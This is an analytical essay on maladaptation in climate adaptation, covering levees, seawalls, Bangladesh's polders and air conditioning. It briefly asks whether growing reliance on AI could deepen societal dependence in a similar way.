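# Maladaptation in climate policy and adjustments to AI that deepen dependence

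## What is maladaptation, and why apply the idea to AI?

Maladaptation is the climate-policy term for a measure meant to reduce harm that leaves the people who take it, or others, more vulnerable than before. A seawall can do this by drawing new building onto a flood plain. *Addressing the risk of maladaptation to climate change* (Magnan, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the word came from biology, where it described species that fit the environment of earlier generations but not their own. Climate researchers adopted it in the 1990s for a more practical worry, that a government or household could spend money on protection and end up in greater danger. They developed the idea for floods, droughts and heat, but the basic pattern is not specific to climate. People facing rapid change in artificial intelligence (AI) also look for ways to protect themselves, and one obvious way is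 to rely on AI more.

### The vocabulary of climate risk

In flood-prone parts of Bangladesh, families that raised chickens for eggs and meat kept losing them when the water rose. Many now raise ducks, which can swim. *Maladaptation*, Schipper's 2020 overview of the field, gives this switch as a good example of adaptation, and it is simple enough to illustrate all the standard terms.

The flood is the hazard. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, uses that word for a physical event or trend that may cause death, injury or damage, so a slow rise in sea level is as much a hazard as a storm. Exposure is the presence of people, livelihoods or property where the hazard could reach them. The family, the house and the birds are all exposed because they are on the flood plain. Vulnerability is the tendency to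 suffer harm in a flood, and it includes a lack of means to cope. Chickens are more vulnerable than ducks because they drown, and a family without savings is more vulnerable than one that can afford to replace lost birds. The IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers*, which contains these definitions, describes risk as arising from the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

Adaptation is adjustment to the actual or expected climate to moderate harm. The ducks make the family less vulnerable but do not change the hazard or the exposure, since the same water still comes into the same yard. Moving to higher ground would lower exposure instead. The IPCC's *Glossary of Terms*, published with its Third Assessment Report in 2001, defines mitigation as human action to reduce the sources of greenhouse gases or enhance the sinks that absorb them. Mitigation acts on the hazard itself, so the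 ducks do not count as mitigation.

Vulnerability is the most central of these terms to maladaptation and the hardest to observe. Schipper reports that some women in Bangladesh get caught at home during floods because social norms forbid them to leave without a male relative. Two people in the same house can therefore face the same flood with very different prospects. She also distinguishes vulnerability from poverty, since poor people often have more experience of hardship and more ways of getting through it.

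### How the definition changed

*Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010), a short editorial that later authors often cite, traces the use of the word in relation to climate to Smit in 1993 and to Burton's *Vulnerability and Adaptive Response in the Context of Climate and Climate Change* (1997). By Barnett and O'Neill's account, Burton held that policies and practices can be maladaptive if they increase vulnerability. Scheraga and Grambsch proposed a different test in 1998: maladaptation can have negative effects as serious as the climate effects that people were trying to avoid. This test counts total damage, so a measure could meet it by doing harm unrelated to climate.

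The IPCC's 2001 glossary defined maladaptation in two parts that do not quite match. The first covers any changes in natural or human systems that "inadvertently increase vulnerability to climatic stimuli". The second covers an adaptation that increases vulnerability when it should have reduced it. A hotel built on protective sand dunes would fall only under the first part, because nobody meant it as adaptation. Magnan and colleagues complain that the IPCC seems unable to decide between planned adaptation that went wrong and spontaneous responses with unpredictable results. Barnett and O'Neill quote only the second part, as do Swart, Prutsch and colleagues in *Avoid maladaptation*, who add that a maladaptive measure may bring short-term benefits, for instance financial ones, and do its harm later. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2007, did not define the term.

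In 2010, Barnett and O'Neill shifted the focus to third parties. They defined maladaptation as action taken "ostensibly" to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change that harms, or makes more vulnerable, "other systems, sectors or social groups". Magnan and colleagues object to the word "other" because it excludes damage to the people who took the action. In one of their cases, from the early 2000s, homeowners at Leisure Bay in Cape Town paid for sandbags to stop winter storms from eroding the bank below their gardens. The bay lost beach, recreational value and tourist income, and the bags broke up into strands of plastic. The houses behind the sandbags also lost value. The 2010 definition covers the lost beach but not the homeowners' own loss, although the same sandbags caused both.

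Schipper leans toward a narrower definition. In her view, the most accepted meaning is a measure that backfires on the group it targets, and extending the term to harm suffered by outsiders distracts from this problem. She reasons that almost every project has drawbacks for someone, whereas making the intended beneficiaries more vulnerable ought to be completely preventable.

Juhola, Glaas and colleagues (2016), in *Redefining maladaptation*, distinguish three outcomes. In rebounding vulnerability, the people a measure targets end up more vulnerable. In shifting vulnerability, people outside the target group do. The third outcome, an erosion of the conditions for sustainable development, indirectly makes the whole society more vulnerable. The standard example of shifting vulnerability is upstream farmers who draw more irrigation water from a river as the climate dries, leaving less for farmers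 downstream. Atteridge and Remling (2017), in *Is adaptation reducing vulnerability or redistributing it?*, expect such shifts to matter more as globalization connects distant places.

Magnan and colleagues accept harm on either side and also consider time. They treat maladaptation as a process, and a measure can be maladaptive because it undermines the capacity or opportunity to adapt later, even if nobody is worse off yet. The IPCC's 2022 definition is the broadest. It covers actions that may lead to a higher risk of adverse climate-related outcomes, including through more greenhouse gas emissions, "increased or shifted vulnerability", more inequitable outcomes or lower welfare, now or in the future. The previous assessment, from 2014, already included lower welfare and future outcomes; the 2022 definition added emissions, shifted vulnerability and inequity.

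| Definition | Harm to others | Harm to the adapter | Purpose and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001 | Not specified | Not specified | Harm is inadvertent; only the second half requires an adaptation |
| Barnett and O'Neill, 2010 | Counts | Left out | The measure is "ostensibly" protective |
| Juhola and colleagues, 2016 | Counts | Counts | The measure is an intentional adaptation |
| Magnan and colleagues, 2016 | Counts | Counts | The measure began as an adaptation |
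| IPCC, 2022 | Counts | Counts | Harm is "most often" unintended |

A broad definition of maladaptation makes the term less informative. Schipper mentions a project in Peru that gave women small loans as part of an adaptation strategy, after which domestic violence rose dramatically because men were jealous of the women's success. She is reluctant to call this maladaptation, since the word would then cover any bad result of any project and would no longer convey anything about climate. But the IPCC's wording refers to welfare, and it is hard to see what in it would exclude this case.

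### Whether intent matters

One of two disputes about intent is whether a measure must have been meant as adaptation to count as maladaptation. Juhola and colleagues and Magnan and colleagues both say it must. Magnan and colleagues concede that climate change is in theory too narrow a frame, because conflict, poverty and the world economy also make people vulnerable. They keep the restriction, arguing that planners could do nothing to avoid maladaptation if it covered every possible driver of harm.

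The other dispute is whether the harm must be unintended. In 2001 the IPCC described it as arising "inadvertently", but in 2022 it said only that maladaptation is "most often" an unintended consequence. Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond unintentionality*, reject this framing. They argue that researchers now find maladaptation in too many sectors and countries for unlucky planning errors to explain it, and that adaptation takes place within unequal political and economic systems, including colonial and racial ones, which predictably reproduce vulnerability. One of their cases is in the Peruvian Andes, where the state came to value high-altitude wetlands for storing water and carbon, blamed herders for degrading them, and pushed Quechua-speaking families off ancestral land in the name of ecosystem protection.

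The frequency of such cases is good evidence that planners should foresee the harm. It is weaker evidence that they want it, although Shah and colleagues attribute some of these outcomes to the design of the social order. A working definition can separate foreseeing harm from intending it. Maladaptation is a measure taken to reduce harm that unintentionally raises vulnerability, now or later, for its users or for others. Here "unintentionally" means only that raising vulnerability was not the purpose, and the harm may have been entirely foreseeable. Barnett and O'Neill's "ostensibly" allows for this because it refers to a measure's supposed purpose, whether or not the planners are sincere.

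### Failure and damage

A measure can also fail without doing harm. Schipper imagines people who receive money to rebuild after a storm but go on living in the rubble and spend the money on livestock or a vehicle. The rebuilding programme fails, but it leaves nobody more exposed to the next storm. Barnett and O'Neill call this unsuccessful adaptation and reserve "maladaptation" for measures that cause harm. Reckien (2023), a later review article, makes the same distinction.

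A measure can also be maladaptive when it achieves its goal. During a drought in 2010, farmers in Nepal dug ponds in a dry riverbed and pumped groundwater onto their crops. When the rains returned, the river flowed differently over the altered bed and flooded large areas that had not flooded before. Magnan and colleagues take the case from research on resilience, where the concern is that guarding against one hazard can weaken protection against another. The ponds may have done what the farmers wanted during the drought, so checking whether a measure met its goal will not reveal this kind of damage.

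Schipper places all these results on one spectrum, from a lasting change for the better, through adaptation that makes no real difference, to irreversibly higher vulnerability. Measures can move along this spectrum. A way of coping that helps people through one bad season may wear them down if the bad seasons continue, and some maladaptive measures can be repaired. The label can also be wrong. Barnett and O'Neill repeat Agrawal and Perrin's warning that outsiders have often called herders' migration during drought maladaptive, while detailed studies show it is a rational, long-established way to keep a livelihood.

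### Five types, "relative to alternatives"

Barnett and O'Neill name at least five ways in which maladaptation arises. An action is maladaptive if, relative to alternatives, it does one of the following:

1. It increases greenhouse gas emissions. Air conditioners that people run through a heatwave add to the warming that brings further heatwaves.
2. It burdens the most vulnerable disproportionately. When a city recovers the cost of a desalination plant through water bills, as Melbourne planned to, poorer households give up a larger share of their income.
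3. It has high opportunity costs, meaning the value of what people forgo by choosing it. Melbourne could have got more water for less money by treating and reusing its wastewater.
4. It reduces the incentive to adapt. Households that have installed rainwater tanks and taken shorter showers have less reason to go on once the government takes over responsibility for supply.
5. It sets paths that limit the choices of future generations. Santa Barbara, in California, built a desalination plant for US$34 million in 1990, had not used it by 2009 because rain was ample, and was still maintaining it.

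The list fits the paper's definition imperfectly. The definition covers only harm to "other" groups, but the fourth type, a weaker incentive to save water in Melbourne's case, affects the same households the plant was supposed to protect. High opportunity cost also fits poorly, because a project that merely uses money badly looks more like a failure than like damage, unless the waste leaves people with too little for the protection they need.

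The phrase "relative to alternatives" applies to all five. It matters because every protective measure costs money and burdens someone. Suppose a town loses 10 houses a year to floods. By 2050, as the hazard grows, it would lose 20 a year if it did nothing, 14 with a new drainage scheme, and 8 if it moved its lowest streets uphill. The drainage scheme looks like a rise in risk compared with the present, a clear gain compared with doing nothing, and a poor choice compared with moving the streets. If it also uses up the money and political will needed to move them, it is maladaptive.

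The verdict changes if people cannot move. Devex's *Why we need to rethink maladaptation* argues that in some places every workable strategy may leave people facing more climate risk, and that the best available one should then count as at least a partial success, even if risk rises slightly. This seems right, and it means that a finding of maladaptation depends on how well the measure was compared with the alternatives. A critic who names no alternative has shown little more than that the measure has drawbacks.

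### The question for AI

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that carries out a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a web browser with little supervision. Delegation means handing a task or decision to any AI system, including an agent. Dependence means that doing without the system has become hard or impossible. An office that drafts its letters with AI but could go back to writing them tomorrow has delegated the work without becoming dependent. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It affects whole societies, whereas dependence can affect a single firm or person.

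Barnett and O'Neill were writing about water, but their first example of a weakened incentive to adapt is "unnecessary dependence on others". Schipper describes a similar case, in which farmers who take out climate insurance switch from drought-resistant crops to insured cash crops. They also leave the networks in which they used to weigh each season's risks, and come to rely on the insurance as their shared knowledge declines. Delegation to AI could follow the same course, but this is an inference from analogy, and the analogy may fail. Still, a firm that hands work to AI agents to keep up with rivals is protecting itself, as is a hospital that buys an AI system to detect AI-assisted attacks on its computers. Such measures are part of societal adaptation to AI, the effort to reduce the expected harm from AI while taking its capabilities and spread as given. Can they leave people more vulnerable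 to AI than the alternatives would, and could enough of them together speed the loss of human influence?

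## How do seawalls and air conditioning raise long-run vulnerability?

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off low ground, and a seawall keeps out the sea. Researchers have studied the areas behind such walls for about eighty years and found that a wall that works can still lead to greater losses. Air conditioning is a newer example, and it is easier to justify because it saves lives.

### From a wall to a higher wall

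A town might build a levee because the river floods its lower streets about once in twenty years. The ordinary floods stop, families lose the habit of carrying their furniture upstairs, and after a generation many residents have never seen water in the street. Riverside land that was cheap because it flooded now looks safe, so developers buy it and build. Every new house is exposed to any flood that exceeds the levee's limit. When such a flood arrives, or nearly does, the owners ask for a higher levee, and by then there are so many of them that the council finds it hard to refuse. The higher levee makes the land look safe again. After a few rounds, nobody can afford to move the town, and it has to keep paying for the levee however high the water gets.

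Researchers call the extra development behind a seawall the levee effect. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) notes that the geographer Gilbert White described it in 1945. The usual explanation is that people feel safer than they are.

Official rules can also encourage building in risky places. In *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, published by the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM), a researcher named Sanchez describes flood maps that divide properties with a single line. Owners on the "minimal risk" side don't have to buy flood insurance or meet strict building standards. This makes living there cheaper, so development concentrates just past the line, where floods can still reach.

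People may also knowingly build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in 1977, in a passage quoted at the head of *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025). Suppose a government would prefer that nobody lived on a certain flood plain. If people settle there anyway, protecting them becomes worth the money, and the government will do it. People can foresee this, so they build unless the law forbids it, and the army engineers follow with dams and levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan made in advance is no longer the best once other people have acted.

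The two explanations call for different policies. If residents misjudge the risk, better maps and warnings should help. If they correctly expect a rescue, warnings will change little, and the government needs to ban building or convince people that it won't rescue them.

### Measuring the levee effect

Governments tend to protect places that are already growing and would have gained houses anyway, so counting the houses behind levees doesn't show whether the levees attracted them. The studies below differ mainly in what they use for comparison.

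*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, compares urban growth on leveed floodplains with growth in the surrounding counties. It combines a national levee database with decades of annual land-cover maps for the contiguous United States, and aligns the sites by year of levee construction. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* gives the scale as thousands of levee systems and about 70 years. After construction, urban growth sped up by 62% on the protected floodplains and by 29% in the counties as a whole, so nearly half of the acceleration may reflect a boom that was happening anyway. Ding and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in how people see the risk. But land-cover maps show only where people build, and settlers who counted on a government rescue would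 produce the same pattern.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with areas that had none. A smaller effect remained decades later. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in two groups of places over the same period and so removes any constant gap between them. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the levees, which is hard to guarantee where engineers chose the sites.

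Ouazad and Kahn studied the largest programme, the levees and floodwalls that followed the US Flood Control Act of 1936 and protected 5% of the country's land. They compared neighbourhoods just inside the protected boundary with those just outside it from 1940 onwards. House prices rose behind the levees, and the share of Black residents fell. Population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others, the closest to a null result in these three studies, so it is unclear whether more people ended up at risk of flooding. It is also unclear whether a breach would destroy more value. It would if prices rose because houses were larger and better equipped, but it might not if the increase came from the land itself, which is still there after a flood.

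The same working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, also fits a model of the government's choice to these data. In the model, a government that can bind its successors builds levees and then lets them wear down, because a promise of upkeep would attract more people. A government that cannot bind its successors builds a substantially larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the flood plain. These results are simulated, but they give some idea of how much expectations could matter.

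Growth behind a wall also depends on what officials permit. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect in the United States weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, and they credit legislation that restricted building on flood plains. The timing is consistent with a federal requirement, introduced in 1973, that properties with federally backed mortgages carry flood insurance. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) describes research on New Jersey in which more than three-quarters of towns had reduced floodplain development since the turn of the century, and around a quarter had ended it. They did so through ordinary zoning changes and permit refusals. The New Jersey figures cover flood plains in general, not only land behind levees, but they show that towns can restrict the building that increases exposure to floods.

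Evidence that protected people prepare less is more limited. In Brisbane, Australia, householders downstream of a dam who had lived through earlier floods did not feel that the dam made them safe, and they kept taking precautions. Evidence in the other direction comes from the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, where an embankment from the 1960s runs along only the west bank. By the government's count of deaths in the 2017 floods, about 3 people per 100,000 died in a rural area behind the embankment and 1 per 100,000 in a rural area across the river, although the water covered a similar share of the land. Each area had between 110,000 and 150,000 inhabitants, so the difference is between about three deaths and one or two.

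A levee can add to risk even if nobody moves in behind it. According to model results published by UC Davis, the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming, but puts up to 8 feet of additional water on the town of Hannibal, Missouri. In the model, up to a third of the homes behind the levee also face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a breach is so destructive. In Juhola and colleagues' terms, the levee shifts vulnerability to Hannibal, and for those homes the vulnerability rebounds.

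### When does growth cancel the protection?

Suppose a flood that would do $10 million of damage to a town has a 1-in-20 chance of happening in any year, so the average loss is $500,000 a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1 in 200 and the average loss to $50,000. If the value of the property behind the levee then grows more than tenfold, and flood damage grows in proportion, the average loss will be higher than it was before the levee.

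A town growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold. If a levee raises that rate by 62%, a figure borrowed loosely from Ding and colleagues, it takes a little under 50.

The sea may not stay where it is, however. A standard formula links the height of a wall to the chance of a flood, and *Impacts of Antarctic fast dynamics on sea-level projections and coastal flood defense* (2016) uses it to weigh the cost of raising levees against the losses from floods:

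$$p = p_0 \, e^{-\alpha(\Delta h - \Delta S)}$$

Here *p₀* is the yearly chance of a flood before any work, Δ*h* is the height that engineers add, Δ*S* is the rise of the sea relative to the land, and α is the rate at which the chance falls with each added metre. With α = 2.3 per metre, each metre cuts the chance tenfold, so one metre of levee lowers the town's chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. If the sea then rises by 60 centimetres, only 40 centimetres of that gain remain, and the chance goes back up to about 1 in 50. Growth of 2.5 times is then enough to bring the average loss back to $0.5 million, which takes 31 years in the slower town and about 19 in the faster one.

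| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage per flood | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee, today's sea | 1 in 20 | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Levee, today's sea, same town | 1 in 200 | $10 million | $0.05 million |
| Levee, today's sea, town 10 times larger | 1 in 200 | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Levee, sea 60 cm higher, town 2.5 times larger | 1 in 50 | $25 million | $0.5 million |
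| No levee, sea 60 cm higher, same town | 1 in 5 | $10 million | $2 million |

The last row matters most for judging whether the levee did harm. If the town grows 2.5 times, its average losses return to their level before the levee. But without the levee, the higher sea would have quadrupled losses even if the town had not grown. Compared with that outcome, the town must again grow more than tenfold before the levee does harm on average.

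Average annual damage can also make a levee look better than it is. A flood that does $100 million of damage once in two centuries has the same annual average as one that does $10 million every twenty years. A town might repair the damage from the smaller flood out of its own budget but never recover from the larger one.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of building near the river. Suppose exposure grows fifteenfold at today's sea level, so that the average annual loss reaches $0.75 million, a quarter of a million more than before the levee. The town has still made a reasonable bargain if firms and households gain more than that extra loss each year, after paying for the levee, from being near the river rather than on the next best site. Rising losses alone therefore don't show that protection failed. Knox (2022) reports that annual flood losses in the United States were $3 billion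 in the second half of the twentieth century, 2.5 times as high as in the first half, despite billions of dollars spent on protection. But the American economy grew by a larger factor over the same period, so losses may well have fallen as a share of the value at risk.

Building behind a flood wall is less reasonable when somebody else pays for the damage. If national taxpayers cover the rebuilding, a developer keeps the gain from a riverside site and has no reason to count the loss. Planners can also make an honest mistake by assuming that the protected town won't change. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* allows only the sea level to change over time, but it acknowledges this simplification and notes that new development can increase the remaining risk. A planner who uses the same method and ignores new development will overestimate how long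 a wall keeps its value.

### Fiji's seawalls and Bangladesh's embankments

In *Dam(n) seawalls*, Piggott-McKellar, Nunn and colleagues (2020) found that two seawalls on Vanua Levu, Fiji, failed to protect communities and made their hold on land and livelihoods less secure. The trouble came from water trapped on the landward side, as if behind a dam, rather than from new building. United States aid paid for one such wall on the island, according to RNZ's *Solving the climate adaptations that can make problems worse*.

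Piggott-McKellar and colleagues blame poor design and construction, including of the associated infrastructure, so this case alone is weak evidence against seawalls in general. But Klöck, Duvat and Nunn (2022) conclude in *Maladaptive diffusion?* that this kind of hard protection rarely succeeds on small islands. It often moves erosion along the shore or makes it worse, and many structures collapse soon after they are built.

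Klöck and colleagues give two reasons why islanders keep building seawalls, based on cases in Fiji, Micronesia, the Maldives and Mauritius. Communities see walls that appear to work elsewhere and conclude that theirs will too. They also come to regard a wall as the proper response to erosion, whether or not it works. Fiji has since begun trying nature-based seawalls through a US$5.7 million project, which started in 2026 and runs until 2031, according to the Adaptation Fund's *Strengthening the Adaptive Capacity of Coastal Communities of Fiji to Climate Change*. It is too early to know whether these walls will do better.

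Bangladesh's embankments are much more extensive. From the 1960s, the government built dikes around inhabited coastal islands to gain land for rice and keep the tides off the crops. Rogers and Overeem, in *Doomed to drown?*, count 139 polders (areas of low land enclosed by dikes), with about 6,000 kilometres of dikes in total.

Before the dikes were built, each flood from the delta's tidal rivers left silt on the land, which made up for the natural sinking of the ground. The dikes kept out the silt along with the water. *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges-Brahmaputra tidal delta* (Auerbach, Goodbred and colleagues, 2015) compared embanked islands with the neighbouring Sundarban mangrove forest, which has no embankments. The islands had lost 1.0 to 1.5 metres of elevation, while the forest had stayed comparatively stable. The paper attributes the loss to missing silt,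 faster soil compaction, the removal of trees and a larger tidal range across the region. In the flood formula, a metre of sinking has the same effect as a metre of sea-level rise, and the islands lost more height than the 60 centimetres in the worked example.

In 2009 Cyclone Aila broke the embankments of several large islands. Because the land had become so low, the tide flooded large areas for up to two years, until people repaired the embankments. The water also left tens of centimetres of silt, as much as would normally settle over decades. Auerbach and colleagues therefore think controlled breaches could raise the land again and at least partly reverse the damage.

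Did the embankments do more harm than good? *Have coastal embankments reduced flooding in Bangladesh?* approaches this by modelling the floods of 1988 to 2012 as they would have been without polders, and the answer depends on the type of flood:

- In the great river and tidal flood of 1998, the embankments protected an estimated 54% of the area.
- In floods caused by rain, which are the most frequent, they increased the flooded area by 6.5% on average, or 334 square kilometres, because of sinking land and poor drainage.
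- When Cyclone Sidr struck in 2007, 35% of the area flooded. Without the embankment failures and the rainwater, the figure would have been 18%.

The polders thus helped in moderate floods but did harm in both common small floods and rare extreme ones. Judging them overall requires forecasting how often each kind of flood will come and valuing the rice grown in the meantime.

The harm fell unevenly. *The unequal distribution of water risks and adaptation benefits in coastal Bangladesh* (Barbour, Adnan and colleagues, 2022) describes local elites and officials who took over embanked land for uses such as aquaculture. Shrimp farmers backed by these elites weakened the embankments by drilling holes to let in salt water. Salinity, waterlogging, lost livelihoods and displacement followed. As in the pattern Shah and colleagues describe, the people who gained had some reason to let the protection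 deteriorate. RNZ reports that the World Bank is nonetheless putting US$400 million into expanding the old barriers. This is understandable, because the dikes have helped leave the land so low that removing them would flood the villages.

### Air conditioning

The case for air conditioning is much stronger than the case for Fiji's seawalls. Heat still kills almost half a million people a year, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in the International Energy Agency's commentary *Staying cool without overheating the energy system* (2025). The best-known evidence that air conditioning prevents such deaths comes from the United States. The economist Alan Barreca and his colleagues reported in 2016 that the effect of very hot days (those averaging above 80 °F, or about 27 °C) on mortality fell by 75% over the twentieth century, with almost all of the fall after 1960. The spread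 of home air conditioning explained essentially the whole decline. Few protective measures have evidence this strong, but it comes from one rich country with a dependable electricity supply, and poorer countries may not get the same result.

The first drawback of air conditioning is its electricity use. According to the IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (2026), cooling buildings uses around 2,900 terawatt-hours a year worldwide. That is 50% more than in 2015 and exceeds the European Union's entire electricity demand. Under current policies, the agency expects another 1,600 terawatt-hours by 2035. Strong El Niños, periodic warmings of the Pacific that raise temperatures in many regions, could add about 700 more if they came every three years. More than 60% of that increase would come from people buying air conditioners sooner, and a household that buys one in a heatwave keeps using it in milder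 years. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the agency's forecast that air conditioning will account for over 20% of the growth in India's electricity demand between 2026 and 2030.

The best-known objection to air conditioning, that its emissions cause more heatwaves, weakens each year as electricity gets cleaner. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reports that renewables generated 33% of the world's electricity in 2025 and forecasts 37% by 2027. It also forecasts that electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, while carbon dioxide emissions from generation rise by 1% and then level off. Emissions per unit of electricity would therefore fall by about 6% in two years.

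Emissions per unit of electricity are not forecast to fall quite fast enough to hold cooling's emissions steady. If cooling grows from 2,900 to 4,500 terawatt-hours by 2035, emissions per unit have to fall by about 36%, or 4.3% a year, but the forecasts imply roughly 2.5% for 2026 and 3.7% for 2027. This calculation assumes that air conditioners run on the average mix of power. Solar panels suit hot afternoons well, but demand stays high after sunset, and in the European heatwaves of June 2026 the gap between midday and evening prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several markets. On a fully clean grid the problem would almost disappear, leaving only leaks of refrigerant gases from air conditioners.

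Air conditioners release waste heat even when they run on clean power. They move heat from a room to the street, adding to the heat stored in concrete and asphalt. The IEA says that city centres can be more than 10 °C hotter than the surrounding countryside during heatwaves, but it gives no separate figure for air conditioners, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to them. The heat they add most affects neighbours who have no air conditioner and open a window instead.

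Air conditioning also creates vulnerability because everyone needs it at the same time. Cooling uses about 10% of the world's electricity over a year but 30% at peak demand. During the heatwaves of early summer 2025, the evening peak was 25% above the off-season average in France, where few homes have air conditioning, and 90% above it in New York, where most do. In India, each extra degree added 7 gigawatts to peak demand in 2024, and the IEA expects this to reach 12 gigawatts by 2030 unless efficiency improves. The heat that makes households depend on air conditioning therefore also makes power cuts more likely, and buildings designed to rely on it, with sealed windows and no shade, are hard to keep cool during a power cut.

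The energy supply for air conditioning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the weather. When a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 reduced the world's seaborne oil and gas trade, eight countries introduced measures on cooling. Six of them, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Singapore, set minimum temperatures for office air conditioning, and the Seychelles government asked public offices to switch it off once a week.

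About 40% of the world's people have access to air conditioning, while more than 80% need cooling for at least part of the year. In East Asia and the Pacific, about 25% of low-income households own a unit, compared with over 75% of the richest. People without one still bear some of the harm from the emissions and waste heat of other people's units. Providing more air conditioners to poorer households would save lives but also increase demand on the grid.

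Air conditioning is clearly better than nothing, but Barnett and O'Neill's test is "relative to alternatives", and there are good alternatives that mostly work alongside it. An air conditioner set to 26 °C with a fan gives the same comfort as one set to 24 °C without, for about 25% less energy. Insulation and exterior shading can cut a building's need for cooling by up to 80%. A city that relies on air conditioners alone, when it could have had shaded and insulated buildings with smaller machines, has probably chosen badly. That criticism doesn't apply to an elderly tenant who buys an air conditioner for an unshaded flat in July, because she can't rebuild the flat in time for that summer's heat.

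### Four mechanisms

Four mechanisms account for most of the damage in these cases, and any of them can occur without the others.

Exposure grows when protection makes a place attractive and draws more people and property within reach of the hazard. This is called the levee effect, and zoning can stop it. Barnett and O'Neill's five types of maladaptation do not include it.

A measure feeds back to the hazard when it makes the damaging event itself larger or more frequent. Examples are the sinking polders, the trapped water in Fiji, the higher river at Hannibal, and the emissions and waste heat of air conditioners. This happens even if nobody feels safer or changes their behaviour, so warnings don't prevent it. The remedies are technical, such as clean power, drainage and controlled breaches.

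Barnett and O'Neill's list includes weaker incentives to adapt, as when a family behind a levee does not raise its house or a developer leaves out shutters. This mechanism is the hardest of the four to observe because the evidence is something people did not do. The Brisbane householders show that experience of past floods can prevent it.

Lock-in occurs when past choices make it very costly to change course. A town that has built over its flood plain cannot easily move, and a building's shape and insulation affect its cooling needs for generations. Lock-in adds no danger on its own, and a town locked into a sound levee may do well for a century. It matters when one of the other mechanisms is also present, because the town may see the danger growing but be unable to afford to change course.

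## How can a maladaptive measure be recognised, and who decides?

Judging a measure to be maladaptive always involves estimating what would have happened without it, because that outcome can't be observed. In the worked example, nobody can observe the town without its levee. Devex notes that few people have considered how well the alternatives would have worked.

The verdict also depends on when the measure is judged, since a levee that looks like a success after three years may look like a mistake after forty. Schipper suggests looking for the loss of later options, which Magnan and colleagues also count as maladaptation. In Discover's *When Climate Adaptation Backfires*, she calls this kind of maladaptation critical. An inspector can check for it early by asking what the town could still do if it decided to stop relying on the levee.

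Someone also has to choose whose vulnerability counts. *'Maladaptation'*, a 2022 report by the news agency AFP, describes a modest fishing village near the mouth of the Volta river in Ghana, where sea barriers stopped the beach from eroding. The barriers worked so well that a large property developer, in league with the local government, took over the land for luxury chalets, and the villagers lost their homes. Judged by erosion or by the value of the property behind them, the barriers succeeded. Better data would help with the comparison and the date, but measurement cannot settle whether a wealthier shoreline makes up for evicting a village.

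### Scores on a continuum

Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023) propose a common procedure for these judgements in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*. Much like Schipper, they place measures on a line between successful adaptation and maladaptation, and they add a way of scoring them.

The procedure begins with a filter, an estimate of how many people a type of measure could protect in theory, from nobody outside one case study to more than 5 billion. Six criteria follow:

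- whether the measure relieves or adds to pressure on ecosystems
- whether it cuts or raises greenhouse gas emissions
- whether it leads to broad social change or only deals with one particular risk
- whether it helps or harms people on low incomes
- whether it helps or harms women and girls
- whether it helps or harms marginalised ethnic groups

The case studies came from a review of adaptation research that had screened 2,032 articles. The team scored each case from 1 to 4 on every criterion for which it gave information. A 1 means harm, a 2 means a neutral or unclear effect, and 3 and 4 mean smaller and larger benefits. For each of 24 types of measure, they averaged the cases' scores on each criterion, then averaged those results, weighting every criterion equally.

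| Type of measure | Average score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Diets and food waste | 3.2 | Lower emissions and less pressure on land; little evidence on equity |
| Nature restoration | 2.8 | Could benefit billions and store carbon; some projects overlooked Indigenous and local knowledge |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 | Strong evidence of help for poor people and women; some lock people into existing power structures |
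| All 24 types | 2.3 | Slightly more benefit than harm |
| Coastal accommodation, such as refitting houses | 1.7 | Small changes; less benefit for households headed by women |
| Insurance | 1.4 | Excludes many poor people; encourages others to carry on as before |
| Coastal infrastructure | 1.0 | Erosion for neighbours, emissions, priority for wealthy areas |

One of the cases behind the lowest score, 1.0, is the Caribbean coast of Colombia, where 1,484 hard structures, mostly protecting tourist sites, have caused substantial erosion. That is the lowest score possible, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no type of measure is at either end of the line.

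The scores mostly reflect side effects and who bears them, so the low score for seawalls does not mean that they fail to stop floods. None of the six criteria counts the deaths or damage a measure prevented, and the filter's estimate of reach is not included in the average. A wall that protects a poor district can earn points for helping people on low incomes, but one that protects a prosperous city earns none for the protection itself and loses some because the city stays as it was.

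The average leaves out criteria for which there is no evidence, so a measure can score well because nobody has studied its weak points. Suppose a change of diet scores 4 on ecosystems, 4 on emissions and 3 on social change, with no evidence about the three groups of people. Its average is 3.7. If later research found no effect on any of those groups, the average would fall to 2.8, despite no evidence of harm. The scale also has one step for harm and two for benefit. A project that greatly improves a wetland (4) and ruins the poor families who live beside it (1) averages 2.5 on those two criteria, above the neutral score of 2.

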